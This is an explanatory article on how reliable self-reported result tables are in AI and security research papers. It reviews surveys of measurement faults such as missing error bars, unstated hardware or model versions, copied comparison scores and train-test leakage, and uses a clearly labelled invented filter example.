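# Reliability of Self-Reported Result Tables in Applied AI and Security Papers

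## How a result table is made and what each number should tell the reader

A result table in a research paper lists what the authors measured, such as how long their program takes, how often it gets the right answer, or how many attacks it stops. In applied AI and computer security, the authors have usually built the program too. A self-reported result is a number that a system's builders measure and publish themselves. In an independent test, someone who did not build the system measures it, normally after publication, if at all.

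Readers of these papers depend on the result table because they cannot confirm that a program is fast by reading about it, whereas anyone with the training can check a proof line by line. Almost every paper on computer systems therefore needs an evaluation, as van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues observed in *SoK*, their 2019 study of how security researchers measure their own defences. The evaluation is also meant to let later researchers show that they have improved on the system. The notes to their talk, *Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security* (2019), describe the incentives. A researcher has an idea, builds a prototype, measures it and writes a paper, which reviewers accept if the numbers are good and reject if they are bad. A second researcher with a sound idea and honest measurements then sees better numbers in the earlier paper and decides not to publish, even though those numbers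 may be better only because of a mistake.

AI research has the same habit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead is more than chance. Shared rules are recent. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

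### An invented example

The filter in the table below, its authors and its numbers are all invented. The filter is an AI-based program that reads each web request before it reaches a website and either lets it through or blocks it as an attack.

| Row | What the authors measured | Result in the paper | What the paper adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Time per request | 2.3 ms, against 2.9 ms for an earlier system | Names no hardware; copies the 2.9 ms from the earlier system's paper |
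| B | Detection | 98% detection rate, 1% false-positive rate, 95% precision | 1,000 benign and 100 malicious requests |
| C | Attacks blocked | 50 of 50 | Nothing further |
| D | Benchmark score | 97.43%, "surpassing" a published 96.8% | 500 cases |

A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second. In row B, the detection rate is the share of malicious requests that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious. The benchmark in row D is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules that many teams use to compare their systems. The word "surpassing" makes the row an attainment claim, a statement that a system has reached a benchmark score, met a standard or beaten the best earlier result. A reader can check some of these figures against each other with arithmetic alone, but checking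 others requires facts that the table does not contain.

### From the experiment to the claim

To report the 2.3 ms in row A, the researchers had to choose a system, set up test conditions, do one or more runs, record raw measurements, summarize them, choose a comparison, and word a claim. A paper can leave out any of these, and what the reader loses depends on which one is missing.

The reader first needs to know which system was measured. For timing purposes, a filter with logging on is a different system from the same filter with logging off. If the paper does not say which version the authors timed, the reader cannot tell which one the 2.3 ms describes. The problem is worse with AI models because companies often serve the same model under different settings. The International Network's guidance therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider that served it and the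 exact version of the test code.

A platform specification states the hardware, operating system, software versions and settings used to produce a result. For timings, Heiser expects at least the processor architecture, number of cores, clock rate and memory size. He says so in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a running list of bad practice on which van der Kouwe and colleagues based their study. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a fast result is due to the filter or the machine. The length of the test requests also matters, because the filter has more text to process in a longer request.

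For an AI benchmark, much of this information is in the harness, the software that gives a model test questions or tasks, provides it with tools and scores its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks and grades results, from the agent harness, which lets the model act through tools. It treats a score for an "agent" as a score for the model and its harness together. Settings can differ even on a simple test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. They word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is) range from 0 to 1. The reader needs to know these settings, although they need not change the result, since Epoch AI found that developers'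 scores on this benchmark matched independent runs.

A run is one complete execution of an experiment. Two runs of the same experiment rarely agree exactly, because other programs compete for the processor, and an AI model that picks its words partly by chance may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for analysing AI scores, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Researchers can fix some of the randomness with a seed, the starting value that determines a program's random choices. Reusing the seed repeats those choices, and changing it gives a different run. A seed does not control all variation, and the International Network points out that a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. If a paper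 omits the number of runs, the reader can't tell whether 2.3 ms is the filter's typical time or its best.

The raw measurements are the individual times, one per request, or in an AI test the individual answers and their grades. Few papers have room to print them, but they show what an average hides, such as requests that crashed or took a hundred times longer than the rest. They also show which cases were counted in the denominator. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure trouble led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini. The resulting percentage is valid as long as the reader knows that it is out of 477 problems rather than 500.

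Researchers then choose a rule for summarising the attempts, and their choice can greatly change the reported figure. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 98%. All three figures describe the same agent, so readers learn very little from "98%" in a table unless they also know the rule.

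A summarised result still needs a baseline, which is the system or setting against which authors compare it. For a security defence, van der Kouwe and colleagues say, the baseline is usually the original system with default settings and no defence switched on. If authors include some of the defence's own requirements in the baseline, the comparison understates the defence's overhead. The baseline is also a measurement, so a paper should report the machine, the number of runs and the method of summarising them for the baseline as well as for the new system.

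The claim comes last, usually as a sentence in the abstract. "The filter took 2.3 ms per request on these requests and this machine" records an experiment. "The filter is faster than earlier systems" also covers requests and machines that the authors never tried. That broader claim may well be true, but the table supports it only as far as the test resembled those other situations. When a paper prints a number without a claim, readers have to guess what the number is evidence for, and they tend to guess in the paper's favor.

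### Averages and their uncertainty

Suppose five runs of the filter gave average times of 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.7 ms. (These times are also made up, since row A doesn't list individual runs.) The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, so here it is 11.5 / 5 = 2.3 ms.

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically lie from that mean. To calculate it, researchers square each run's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. Here that is √(0.28 / 4), or about 0.26 ms. They report it to show how much the system itself varies, and more runs do not generally make it smaller.

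The standard error is the estimated uncertainty of the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.26 / √5, or about 0.12 ms. It shrinks with more independent measurements, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Miller gives the usual formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here yields 2.07 to 2.53 ms. If the team repeated the exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. But the 1.96 assumes many measurements. With only five runs, the standard correction, Student's t, replaces it with 2.78, which widens the interval to 1.97 to 2.63 ms.

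Spread means any such statement of how much a result varies. An unlabelled "±" is ambiguous, since "2.3 ± 0.26" and "2.3 ± 0.12" can describe the same five runs, the first giving the standard deviation and the second the standard error. The author checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, asks authors to say which of the two an error bar shows. It also asks them to name the source of the variation, such as a new random starting point or a different split between training and test data.

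Each answer on a benchmark is either right or wrong, so the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A system that gets 80% of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88%. On 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so the interval shows how much the score might have changed with a different draw. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so ten translations of the same arithmetic problem do not count as ten questions. Miller recommends that every table give the number of questions and print the standard error beneath each score.

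Readers can't use any of this arithmetic to detect a badly designed test. If a test times the wrong thing, running it a million times produces a tiny standard error around the wrong number.

### Complete, relevant, sound, reproducible

A good evaluation needs more than a small error bar. Van der Kouwe and colleagues name four requirements, and when they applied them to 50 published security papers, they found only one without a flaw.

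An evaluation is complete if it tests every contribution that the authors claim and shows the extent of any harm the system does. If a paper claims that the filter is fast and uses little memory but reports only times, its evaluation is incomplete. The study also counts an average reported without any measure of spread as incomplete, because readers cannot interpret the results without knowing how much they vary.

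A measurement is relevant if the reader can learn something meaningful about the system from it. For example, a defence might slow a program down only when the program calls the operating system. A test on a workload that mostly does arithmetic and rarely makes such calls will find almost no slowdown. That result is accurate, but it doesn't show how much the defence slows programs that call the operating system often.

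Soundness means that the numbers measure what they are meant to measure, with reasonable accuracy and repeatability. Heiser gives an example of an unsound number. A modified network program handles 10% less traffic than the original, and its developers report a 10% overhead, meaning extra processing. But the original kept the processor 60% busy, and the new version keeps it 100% busy. Processor time per unit of traffic has risen from 60/100 to 100/90, an increase of 85%.

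Finally, an evaluation is reproducible if the paper gives enough information for others to build the system and test it in the same way. "We used a standard server" is too vague, but a paper provides most of the necessary information if it states the processor model, memory size and operating system release and makes the test requests available to download.

An experiment can meet some of the four criteria and fail others. For example, anyone could rerun the workload that only does arithmetic and get the same reassuring answer, so that experiment is reproducible but not relevant. The scheme has been tried on a limited range of results, because it was devised mainly for measuring the speed of security defences. *Benchmarking Flaws Undermine Security Research*, a later magazine version of the study by van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues, adds that the level of security a defence provides is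 even harder to measure properly. But the definitions don't mention speed, and they fit rows B, C and D just as well as row A.

### A missing fact and a wrong result

Some faults make a number false. If a task used to take 5 seconds and now takes 20, the slowdown is 300%, so a paper that reports 75% is wrong, and more detail about the experiment would not correct it. Van der Kouwe and colleagues use this case to illustrate bad arithmetic.

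Other faults do not change the number but remove the information a reader needs to judge it. If a paper does not name its hardware, nobody can reproduce the exact result, but van der Kouwe and colleagues write in the magazine version that the omission "does not affect the validity of the results". That seems right for a single timing, since the filter did take that long on whatever machine was used. It is less reassuring for a comparison, because the unnamed hardware may explain the difference, and they concede in the same passage that the results may become less comparable.

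A paper is underspecified when it gives too little information to tell whether its method was sound. Suppose a paper reports training a filter on one collection of requests and testing it on another, but does not mention whether the two overlap. If they do not overlap, the detection rate may be as good as it looks. If they do, the filter was tested partly on requests it was trained on, and the rate may be too high. In their survey, van der Kouwe and colleagues put such cases in a separate category from "correct" and "flawed". They worked only from the printed papers and did not contact the authors, so they had roughly the same information as a reviewer. They count underspecification as a problem even when the unreported method is sound, because it makes it harder to repeat the test or compare a later system fairly.

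One published paper compared its system with Heiser's but gave no data on how Heiser's had been run. The public release of Heiser's system came with debugging switched on by default, and switching it off makes the system massively faster. Heiser strongly suspects that the comparison used the wrong settings, but the paper lacks the one line about settings that would confirm this or rule it out.

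## How often published papers have these faults

Heiser put his list of bad measuring habits online in 2010, after repeatedly seeing them in the computer systems papers he reviewed. The list's only estimate of frequency is his guess that 10% of the papers he reviews mistake a drop in throughput for the full overhead, as in the earlier network example. Van der Kouwe and colleagues, including Heiser, later checked published papers on security defences and found this mistake in 16 of the 43 papers where it was possible. Two more papers gave too little information to tell. The guess and the count cover different fields, so they need not match, but the gap is wide enough to be a good reason for counting faults rather than guessing how common they are.

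### Security defences in 2010 and 2015

Van der Kouwe and colleagues examined 50 papers, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015. These were all the papers at the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE Security & Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS) in those years that presented a defence which protects existing software while it runs and might slow it down. Two readers independently checked each paper against a list of 22 faults, marking it correct, flawed, underspecified or not applicable on each one. They disagreed about eight papers, mostly over the extent of a fault that both had noticed. In only two cases, the discussion added a fault that one of them had missed.

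The readers judged 851 cases, counting only faults that could occur in the paper concerned. They marked 256 (30%) as flawed or underspecified and reported an average of 5.0 faults per paper. The study's totals differ slightly, with 256 cases in the text, 254 in the bottom row of the results table, and 253 in a separate breakdown by severity. Each total rounds to 30% of the 851 cases.

The most common fault was failing to report how much results varied. Of the 50 papers, 40 (80%) gave no indication of this or left it unclear. The next most common was the unjustified use of only part of a benchmark suite, a collection of test programs meant to represent many kinds of work. Of the 42 papers that used such suites, 29 (69%) left out some programs without a good reason or did not make clear whether they had. This can make a defence look better than it is. For instance, a defence that slows down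 memory operations will show a smaller average overhead if the program that uses memory most heavily is left out. Judging by which programs tended to be dropped, van der Kouwe and colleagues think it very likely that the published averages understate the real slowdown. In addition, 23 papers measured running time but not other important overheads such as memory use.

The rate was 30% in both 2010 and 2015, so Heiser's list had made no visible difference to security papers in five years. Only one fault, claiming an untested contribution, became significantly rarer, falling from 6 of 16 papers in 2010 to none of 34 in 2015. Other faults may have changed too, but the 2010 sample is too small to reveal a moderate change.

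Much of this could have been avoided with little effort. In *Benchmarking Crimes*, an earlier version of the study, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) point out that authors usually already have the data they need to state the spread, the hardware and the software versions. Their full advice also covers harder matters, such as choosing a proper baseline and testing the operations that a defence is likely to slow down. They calculate that if every author had followed all of it, the average number of faults would have fallen by almost two thirds, and the number of papers with no faults would have risen from one to nine.

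The same version describes the limits of the count. Some judgements are subjective, although the readers were lenient in borderline cases. The sample also contains only accepted papers. Reviewers may have rejected the worst papers or favoured those whose hidden faults made the results look better, and the survey cannot separate these effects. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and believe that most faults were unintentional.

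### Later surveys and their readers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020; published at USENIX Security in 2022) checked 30 papers from the previous decade of leading security conferences for ten faults, mostly in how researchers collect data, train a system and score it. One fault is "data snooping", in which training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as malware that appeared later than the samples in the test. Another is spurious correlation. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, a detector can score well by learning only the addresses. Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations in 20% of the papers and at least three of the ten faults in every paper. Unlike van der Kouwe and colleagues, they also asked the papers' authors for feedback.

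Several of the same researchers later studied work on language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences. The papers either used language models for security tasks or studied the security of the models themselves. Two reviewers from a team of 15 checked each paper for nine faults, without seeing each other's first marks. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The marks therefore depended a good deal on judgement, although the reviewers settled most differences in short conversations and took only 25 of 648 decisions to a larger group. Every paper had at least one fault, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults that the reviewers marked as present or likely.

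*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga, Geimer and Maurice, 2026) surveys 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through a processor's behaviour. The papers come from the same four security conferences and four on computer architecture. The team adapted the list by van der Kouwe and colleagues into 19 faults and judged each paper against its own claims, so a paper about a feature of one processor was not at fault for testing only that processor. One researcher coded each paper and a second checked the coding, which is a weaker safeguard than two separate readings because the second person has already seen an answer. The team found an average of 5.72 full or partial faults per paper, and every paper had at least one.

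*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a different kind of document, the technical reports that developers publish with open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It sampled 40 of the 64 eligible reports published since 2020, drawn at random within each year. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each coded every report, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every supporting quotation appeared in the report, but no human had checked whether the models had understood it. The two coders agreed well on whether a report stated more than one run (a kappa of 0.78) and poorly on whether it described the training data fully (0.30). High agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, since two language models can misread a sentence in the same way. The sample also excludes models whose library documentation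 links to no report, and these are probably the worst documented.

### Which faults persist

The table below compares similar faults from four of the surveys. The counts include partial, unclear and likely cases. A dash means the survey has no comparable figure.

| Fault | van der Kouwe and colleagues: defences, 2010 and 2015 | Fayolle and colleagues: side channels, 2014–2024 | Evertz and colleagues: language-model security, 2023–2024 | Türkoğlu: open-weight models, 2020–2026 |
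|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread or repeated run | 40 of 50 | – | – | 36 of 40 |
| Unfair comparison or copied scores | 6 of 15 | 37 of 52 | – | 22 of 40 |
| Software or model version missing | 12 of 50 | 22 of 80 | 62 of 72 | – |
| Test data may overlap with training data | 4 of 5 | – | 47 of 72 | – |
| Code or documentation missing | – | 61 of 83 | – | – |
| Hardware missing | 11 of 50 | 3 of 83 | – | – |

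Missing spread is as common in the newest documents as in the oldest. Only 4 of the 40 model reports state more than one training run or give a spread across runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onward does. The reasons differ, because repeating a timing test may take an afternoon, whereas retraining a language model costs the whole training budget again. Türkoğlu therefore suggests that developers who cannot afford a second run at least say that there was only one. The count covers only training runs, so some of these developers may have tested their finished model several times.

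Unfair comparisons also persist. Of the 52 papers that compared themselves with earlier work, Fayolle and colleagues marked 35 (67.3%) as making plainly unfair comparisons and could not clearly judge two more. Most of the 35 compared their results with raw numbers from papers that had used different hardware, settings or assumptions. The 2.9 ms in row A of the invented filter example is a copied number of this kind. Fayolle and colleagues did not mark as unfair two papers that made such a comparison but acknowledged that it was unfair.

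In the model reports, 22 of 40 developers took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, and only 8 reran the rival models under one setup. Copying a score is not always a fault, because outsiders cannot run every model. But readers need to know which scores are copied, because a gap between two models may come from a difference between the tests. Developers also presented 73 features of design or training as new, but they compared the model with and without the feature, holding its size and training data fixed, for only 19 of them.

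Papers omit version numbers for AI models, as they have for ordinary software. Evertz and colleagues could not identify the exact model in 53 of 72 papers (73.6%), and nine more papers had the same problem in part. This was the most common fault on their list, and none of the affected papers mentioned it. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions released months apart, and people often run open models in compressed forms that behave differently from the original.

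Access to code has improved from a low level. Fayolle and colleagues found no usable code, materials or documentation for 41 of the 83 side-channel papers (49.4%), and only part of the material for another 20. The share without any fell as conferences introduced artifact evaluation, in which reviewers examine the code and data released with a paper. Papers at security conferences had fewer faults overall than papers at architecture conferences, and they seem to have improved since 2020, when USENIX Security began artifact evaluation. Architecture papers show no such improvement, and more than half still came without code after their conferences adopted the practice. However, the sample has few architecture papers from before 2020, so the comparison over time is weak for that group. The timing is consistent with artifact evaluation having helped, but expectations at the security conferences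 may have been rising anyway.

Authors now test on slightly more machines, and since 2020 they have run more benchmarks per paper. Fayolle and colleagues saw no similar trend in the number of configurations that authors tried, such as different noise levels or thresholds.

Few faults have clearly become rare. Untested claims disappeared between 2010 and 2015, and this is the better evidence of progress because the same readers applied the same list to the same kind of paper. Only two of the side-channel papers failed to name the processor and one named it incompletely, while 11 of 50 defence papers lacked a proper description of the hardware. This difference does not show progress over time, because side-channel researchers study the processor itself and could hardly write a paper without naming it. Another fault, reporting only the ratios between overheads and not the overheads themselves,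 was absent from the start. None of the 48 defence papers that could have had this fault did.

### Why the totals do not share a scale

Whether the defence papers or the side-channel papers look worse depends on whether partial and underspecified cases are counted. Defence papers average 5.0 faults out of about 17 that could apply to a typical paper, and side-channel papers average 5.72 out of about 16. Adding up the rows of both tables, with partial and underspecified cases included, gives 30% of applicable cases for the defence papers and 35% for the side-channel papers. Without them, the shares are 27% and 22%.

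The order is reversed because Fayolle and colleagues also counted information as underspecified when it was in the paper but scattered or incomplete, so the category covers far more of their cases.

The lists of faults also differ. Row A of the invented table gives a time without hardware or spread and compares it with a copied number. Van der Kouwe and colleagues would count the missing hardware, the missing spread and perhaps the comparison. Fayolle and colleagues would count the missing processor and the unfair comparison, but not the missing spread. Türkoğlu's coding covers the copied score and the number of runs, but not the machine used for a timing. The same row would therefore add different faults to each total, and readers couldn't tell from the total which faults were counted.

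Some lists also count one weakness twice. Fayolle and colleagues include an entry for evaluations designed to show off performance, which they note usually results from other faults on their list, such as an unfair comparison or a test on a single machine. Shorter lists can miss weaknesses. Arp and colleagues found at least three faults in every paper and Evertz and colleagues found at least one, but this doesn't mean the field had improved by 2024, because Evertz and colleagues replaced most of Arp's entries with faults specific to language models.

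A survey's overall fault rate depends on its mix of topics, even when the list of faults stays the same. Evertz and colleagues found that papers on repairing software vulnerabilities had on average 28% of the nine faults fully present. Papers on fuzzing, which searches for bugs by feeding a program many generated inputs, averaged 15%, so a survey with more of them would have reported a lower overall rate.

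Finally, authors who attempt less have fewer chances to go wrong. For example, they cannot average incorrectly across a benchmark suite if they never average at all. Leaving out a comparison also rules out an unfair one, but Fayolle and colleagues count the omission as a fault. They remark that an unfair comparison may be worse than none, since it creates a false sense of superiority, but they count each as one fault in the total.

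### Faults and wrong results

A fault count shows how often authors broke a rule of good measurement, not how far their numbers are from the truth. The few attempts to estimate that error have produced widely varying results.

The clearest case is a mistake in averaging. Authors often express overhead as a ratio, such as 1.2 for a program that takes 20% longer, and then average the ratios over several programs. The right average for ratios is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root, but many authors used the ordinary mean. Van der Kouwe and colleagues were able to recalculate the figures for eight of these papers. In four, the two averages differed by less than 1%. In three, the ordinary mean overstated the overhead by between 2% and 16%, and in the worst case it was more than twice the correct figure. In these last four papers, the mistake made the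 authors' own defence look slower than it was.

When a paper omits information, there is usually nothing to recalculate. Van der Kouwe and colleagues expect that failing to report the spread of results does relatively little harm if the researchers set up their experiments correctly. They did not repeat the experiments, so this is an informed opinion.

One experiment by Evertz and colleagues shows how much results can depend on an unreported model version. They rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts and tried it with three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family, because the original paper identified the model only as GPT-4. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts caught ranged from 41% to 82%. A reader who knew only the family name could not have predicted whether the method would miss about a fifth of hateful posts or more than half.

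When Evertz and colleagues deliberately added a fifth of the test set to a model's training data, its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11, enough to seriously inflate a published result. But of the 47 papers marked for leakage in the survey, 27 were marked only as "likely", for example because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. To check for such leakage in one plausible case, the team gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from a public collection of software vulnerabilities. None of the models completed any of them correctly, or even approximately. The team therefore found no sign of leakage in a dataset where they had expected some, but this does not rule it out, because a model can learn from text that it cannot recite.

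## Unstated hardware, software versions and settings

In row A of the invented table, the filter takes 2.3 ms per request and an earlier system takes 2.9 ms, but the authors name no hardware for either. If running time depended only on the processor's clock speed, a program that took 2.9 ms at 2.7 GHz would take 2.3 ms at 3.4 GHz, so a difference in machines could account for the whole improvement. In practice, many other parts of a platform also affect running time.

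### How one program gives different times

The operating system receives each request from the network and hands it to the filter. How long this handover takes depends on the operating system's version. For example, security patches for the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, disclosed in 2018, slowed these handovers on many processors. A filter that frequently calls the operating system tends to lose more time to such patches than one that mostly does arithmetic.

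The filter then runs its AI model, multiplying numbers that represent the request by the model's parameters. Two processors with the same clock rate can differ in how many multiplications they do per cycle. The clock rate also varies, since many processors speed up when few cores are busy and slow down when they get hot. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, mention that even room temperature can distort a comparison.

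The processor also has to read the parameters from memory. If a model takes up 100 megabytes and the memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second, reading the model once takes 2 ms, however fast the processor is. Memory that is twice as fast halves that time, and a cache (the small, fast memory inside a processor) may cut it much further if the whole model fits.

An accelerator, such as a graphics processor, does many multiplications at once, but the computer must copy each request to it and the answer back. Accelerators usually work most efficiently on a batch, a group of requests processed together. Suppose one handles a batch of 32 requests in 16 ms. Authors can divide 16 by 32 and report 0.5 ms per request, although nobody gets an answer in less than 16 ms. Both figures are correct, but a website owner who wants to know how long visitors will wait needs the 16 ms figure.

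A program may run faster or slower after an update to its libraries or to the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. On a rented cloud machine, other customers' programs may compete for the same memory and cache, and the provider may use different processors for the same machine type at different times.

Repeated runs on the same setup will show the effects of the conditions that change from minute to minute, but not of those that stay fixed throughout an experiment.

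### Settings that few authors would think to report

Mytkowicz and colleagues measured how large such fixed effects can be. They tested whether the C compiler gcc produces faster programs at O3, a heavy optimisation setting, than at the next level down, O2. They timed 12 programs from a standard benchmark suite, SPEC CPU2006, and divided the O2 time by the O3 time, so a result above 1 meant O3 had helped. They then changed two things unrelated to the question.

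One was the size of the environment variables, which are short pieces of text, such as the user's name, that a Unix system passes to every program it starts. The researchers lengthened a variable that none of the programs used. The system loads this text into memory before some of the program's working data, so a longer text moves that data to different addresses, and the processor handles data at some addresses faster than at others. For a program called lbm, the measured speed-up from O3 ranged from 0.88 (12% slower) to 1.09 (9% faster), depending on the length of the unused variable.

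The other was link order, the order in which a build tool joins the compiled pieces of a program into one file. The team built perlbench in 33 different orders and measured speed-ups from 0.92, which is a slowdown, to 1.10. Elsewhere they give the range as a 7% slowdown to an 8% speed-up, but both ranges run from slower to faster. On their newer machine, a Core 2, link order could reverse the result for 5 of the 12 programs, and environment size could reverse it for 4.

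These are the extreme cases. On the Core 2, the median gap between a program's highest and lowest speed-up was 0.02 for link order and 0.01 for environment size. On an older Pentium 4, the medians were 0.08 and 0.04.

The problem persisted even though each setup had five runs at each optimisation level and the confidence intervals were narrow. The average speed-up of the whole suite still varied by 7% across 66 memory layouts, so averaging over many programs was not enough. The team could not find one good layout to recommend, because the best link order for perlbench on one machine was not the best on the other. Intel's compiler showed the same kind of effect as gcc.

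Their main remedy is to vary the irrelevant settings on purpose. For perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, ran each combination three times and estimated that O3 gave a speed-up of 1.007 ± 0.003. This gain of under 1% is far smaller than the differences between single setups.

Memory layout can threaten a small reported speed-up, but a tenfold one would be safe. Mytkowicz and colleagues looked at 88 papers with evaluations from four conferences in 2007 and 2008 and found that the median reported speed-up was 10%, small enough for memory layout to hide or imitate. None of the papers dealt with the problem adequately. The speed-up in row A is 2.9 / 2.3, or 1.26, which is larger than most of the shifts from memory layout, but two unnamed machines may also differ in other ways.

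The processors in the study are now old, and the team had turned off a Linux security feature that places part of a program's working data at a random address in each run. With the feature on, the effect of environment size would probably appear as variation between runs, which authors can average out. Link order would still be a problem because it stays fixed once the program is built.

### The same AI model under different settings

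AI benchmarks usually measure accuracy rather than speed, so other settings matter. The four implementations of GPQA-Diamond that Epoch AI compared differ in their prompts and default temperatures. Only two of the four include an instruction to think step by step.

Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, while keeping reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, on high. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect of a few points. Prompt wording mattered more for some older models.

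The harness has a clearer effect when a model works as an agent. Epoch AI reports that switching the agent harness (or "scaffold") changed results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface through which the harness calls the model can also affect results, according to self-reported figures from two developers. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and a standard one that many companies support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

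Several companies may serve the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs each, and every model's score differed between providers. Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The larger gpt-oss model needed a limit above 32,000 tokens for this test, which some providers did not allow.

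When requests for gpt-oss went to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Even careful authors who had requested high effort would have reported that setting without knowing that the provider had not applied it.

These provider differences are probably larger than the ones a careful evaluator would publish. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them as wrong answers, but for its public results it normally makes sure no errors remain. Authors therefore need to explain how they treated failed requests when they report a score.

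The model version can matter as much as any of these settings, as the hate-speech experiment by Evertz and colleagues showed.

### How often papers state what they tested

The largest count of missing settings comes from *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). The study used the research catalogue OpenAlex to identify 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers available in machine-readable form. The rates below come from the full texts.

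| Detail stated in the full text | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The last row covers six settings: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, prompting strategy, tools, the harness, and whether several agents worked together. The share of papers that gave all six rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Coding papers were the most likely to do so, at 2.4%, but only 5% of them gave a test date, compared with 28% of medical papers.

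The 1.2% figure somewhat understates how informative the literature is, because Gringras and Salahshoor count a setting as undisclosed if the paper doesn't mention it. If researchers give a model exam questions and never mention tools, most readers will assume it had none, and they will usually be right. Readers have less basis for guessing whether reasoning was on. The extraction of these settings may also contain errors. Two people checked six other fields, such as which model a paper tested, but not these. Medical and education papers were over-represented among the available full texts.

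The audit gives no overall rate for naming the exact model version, but it includes 563 papers with usable full text whose abstracts identify the main model only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. Of these, 189 (about a third) named an identifiable OpenAI model in the full text. Reporting seems better in leading medical journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Ko and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 159 papers in those journals and found the model version in 96.9%, the exact prompt in 49.1% and the handling of randomness in 15.1%. The rate for model versions is far above the one Evertz and colleagues found in security research, but the two reviews may not have required the same precision.

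Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor settings might add up. They take a published score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and reduce it to 9.9% in nine steps, such as removing tools. Six of the steps are estimates from related experiments, and the other three rest on direct comparisons that each also change the model, so the total drop is not a measured effect of settings.

### When the omission matters

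Van der Kouwe and colleagues list unstated hardware and unstated software versions as harming only reproducibility, though their table marks just the property that each fault affects most. They also leave both out of their high-impact group, the faults they think should make reviewers demand a revision.

That view suits the papers they studied. A defence paper usually reports overhead, and its authors normally time the program with and without the defence on one machine. A faster processor shortens both times, so much of its effect cancels out. Fayolle and colleagues, who study attacks on processors, count a missing processor model as harming completeness and soundness as well. This suits their field, because a new processor generation can contain undocumented changes that stop an attack from working.

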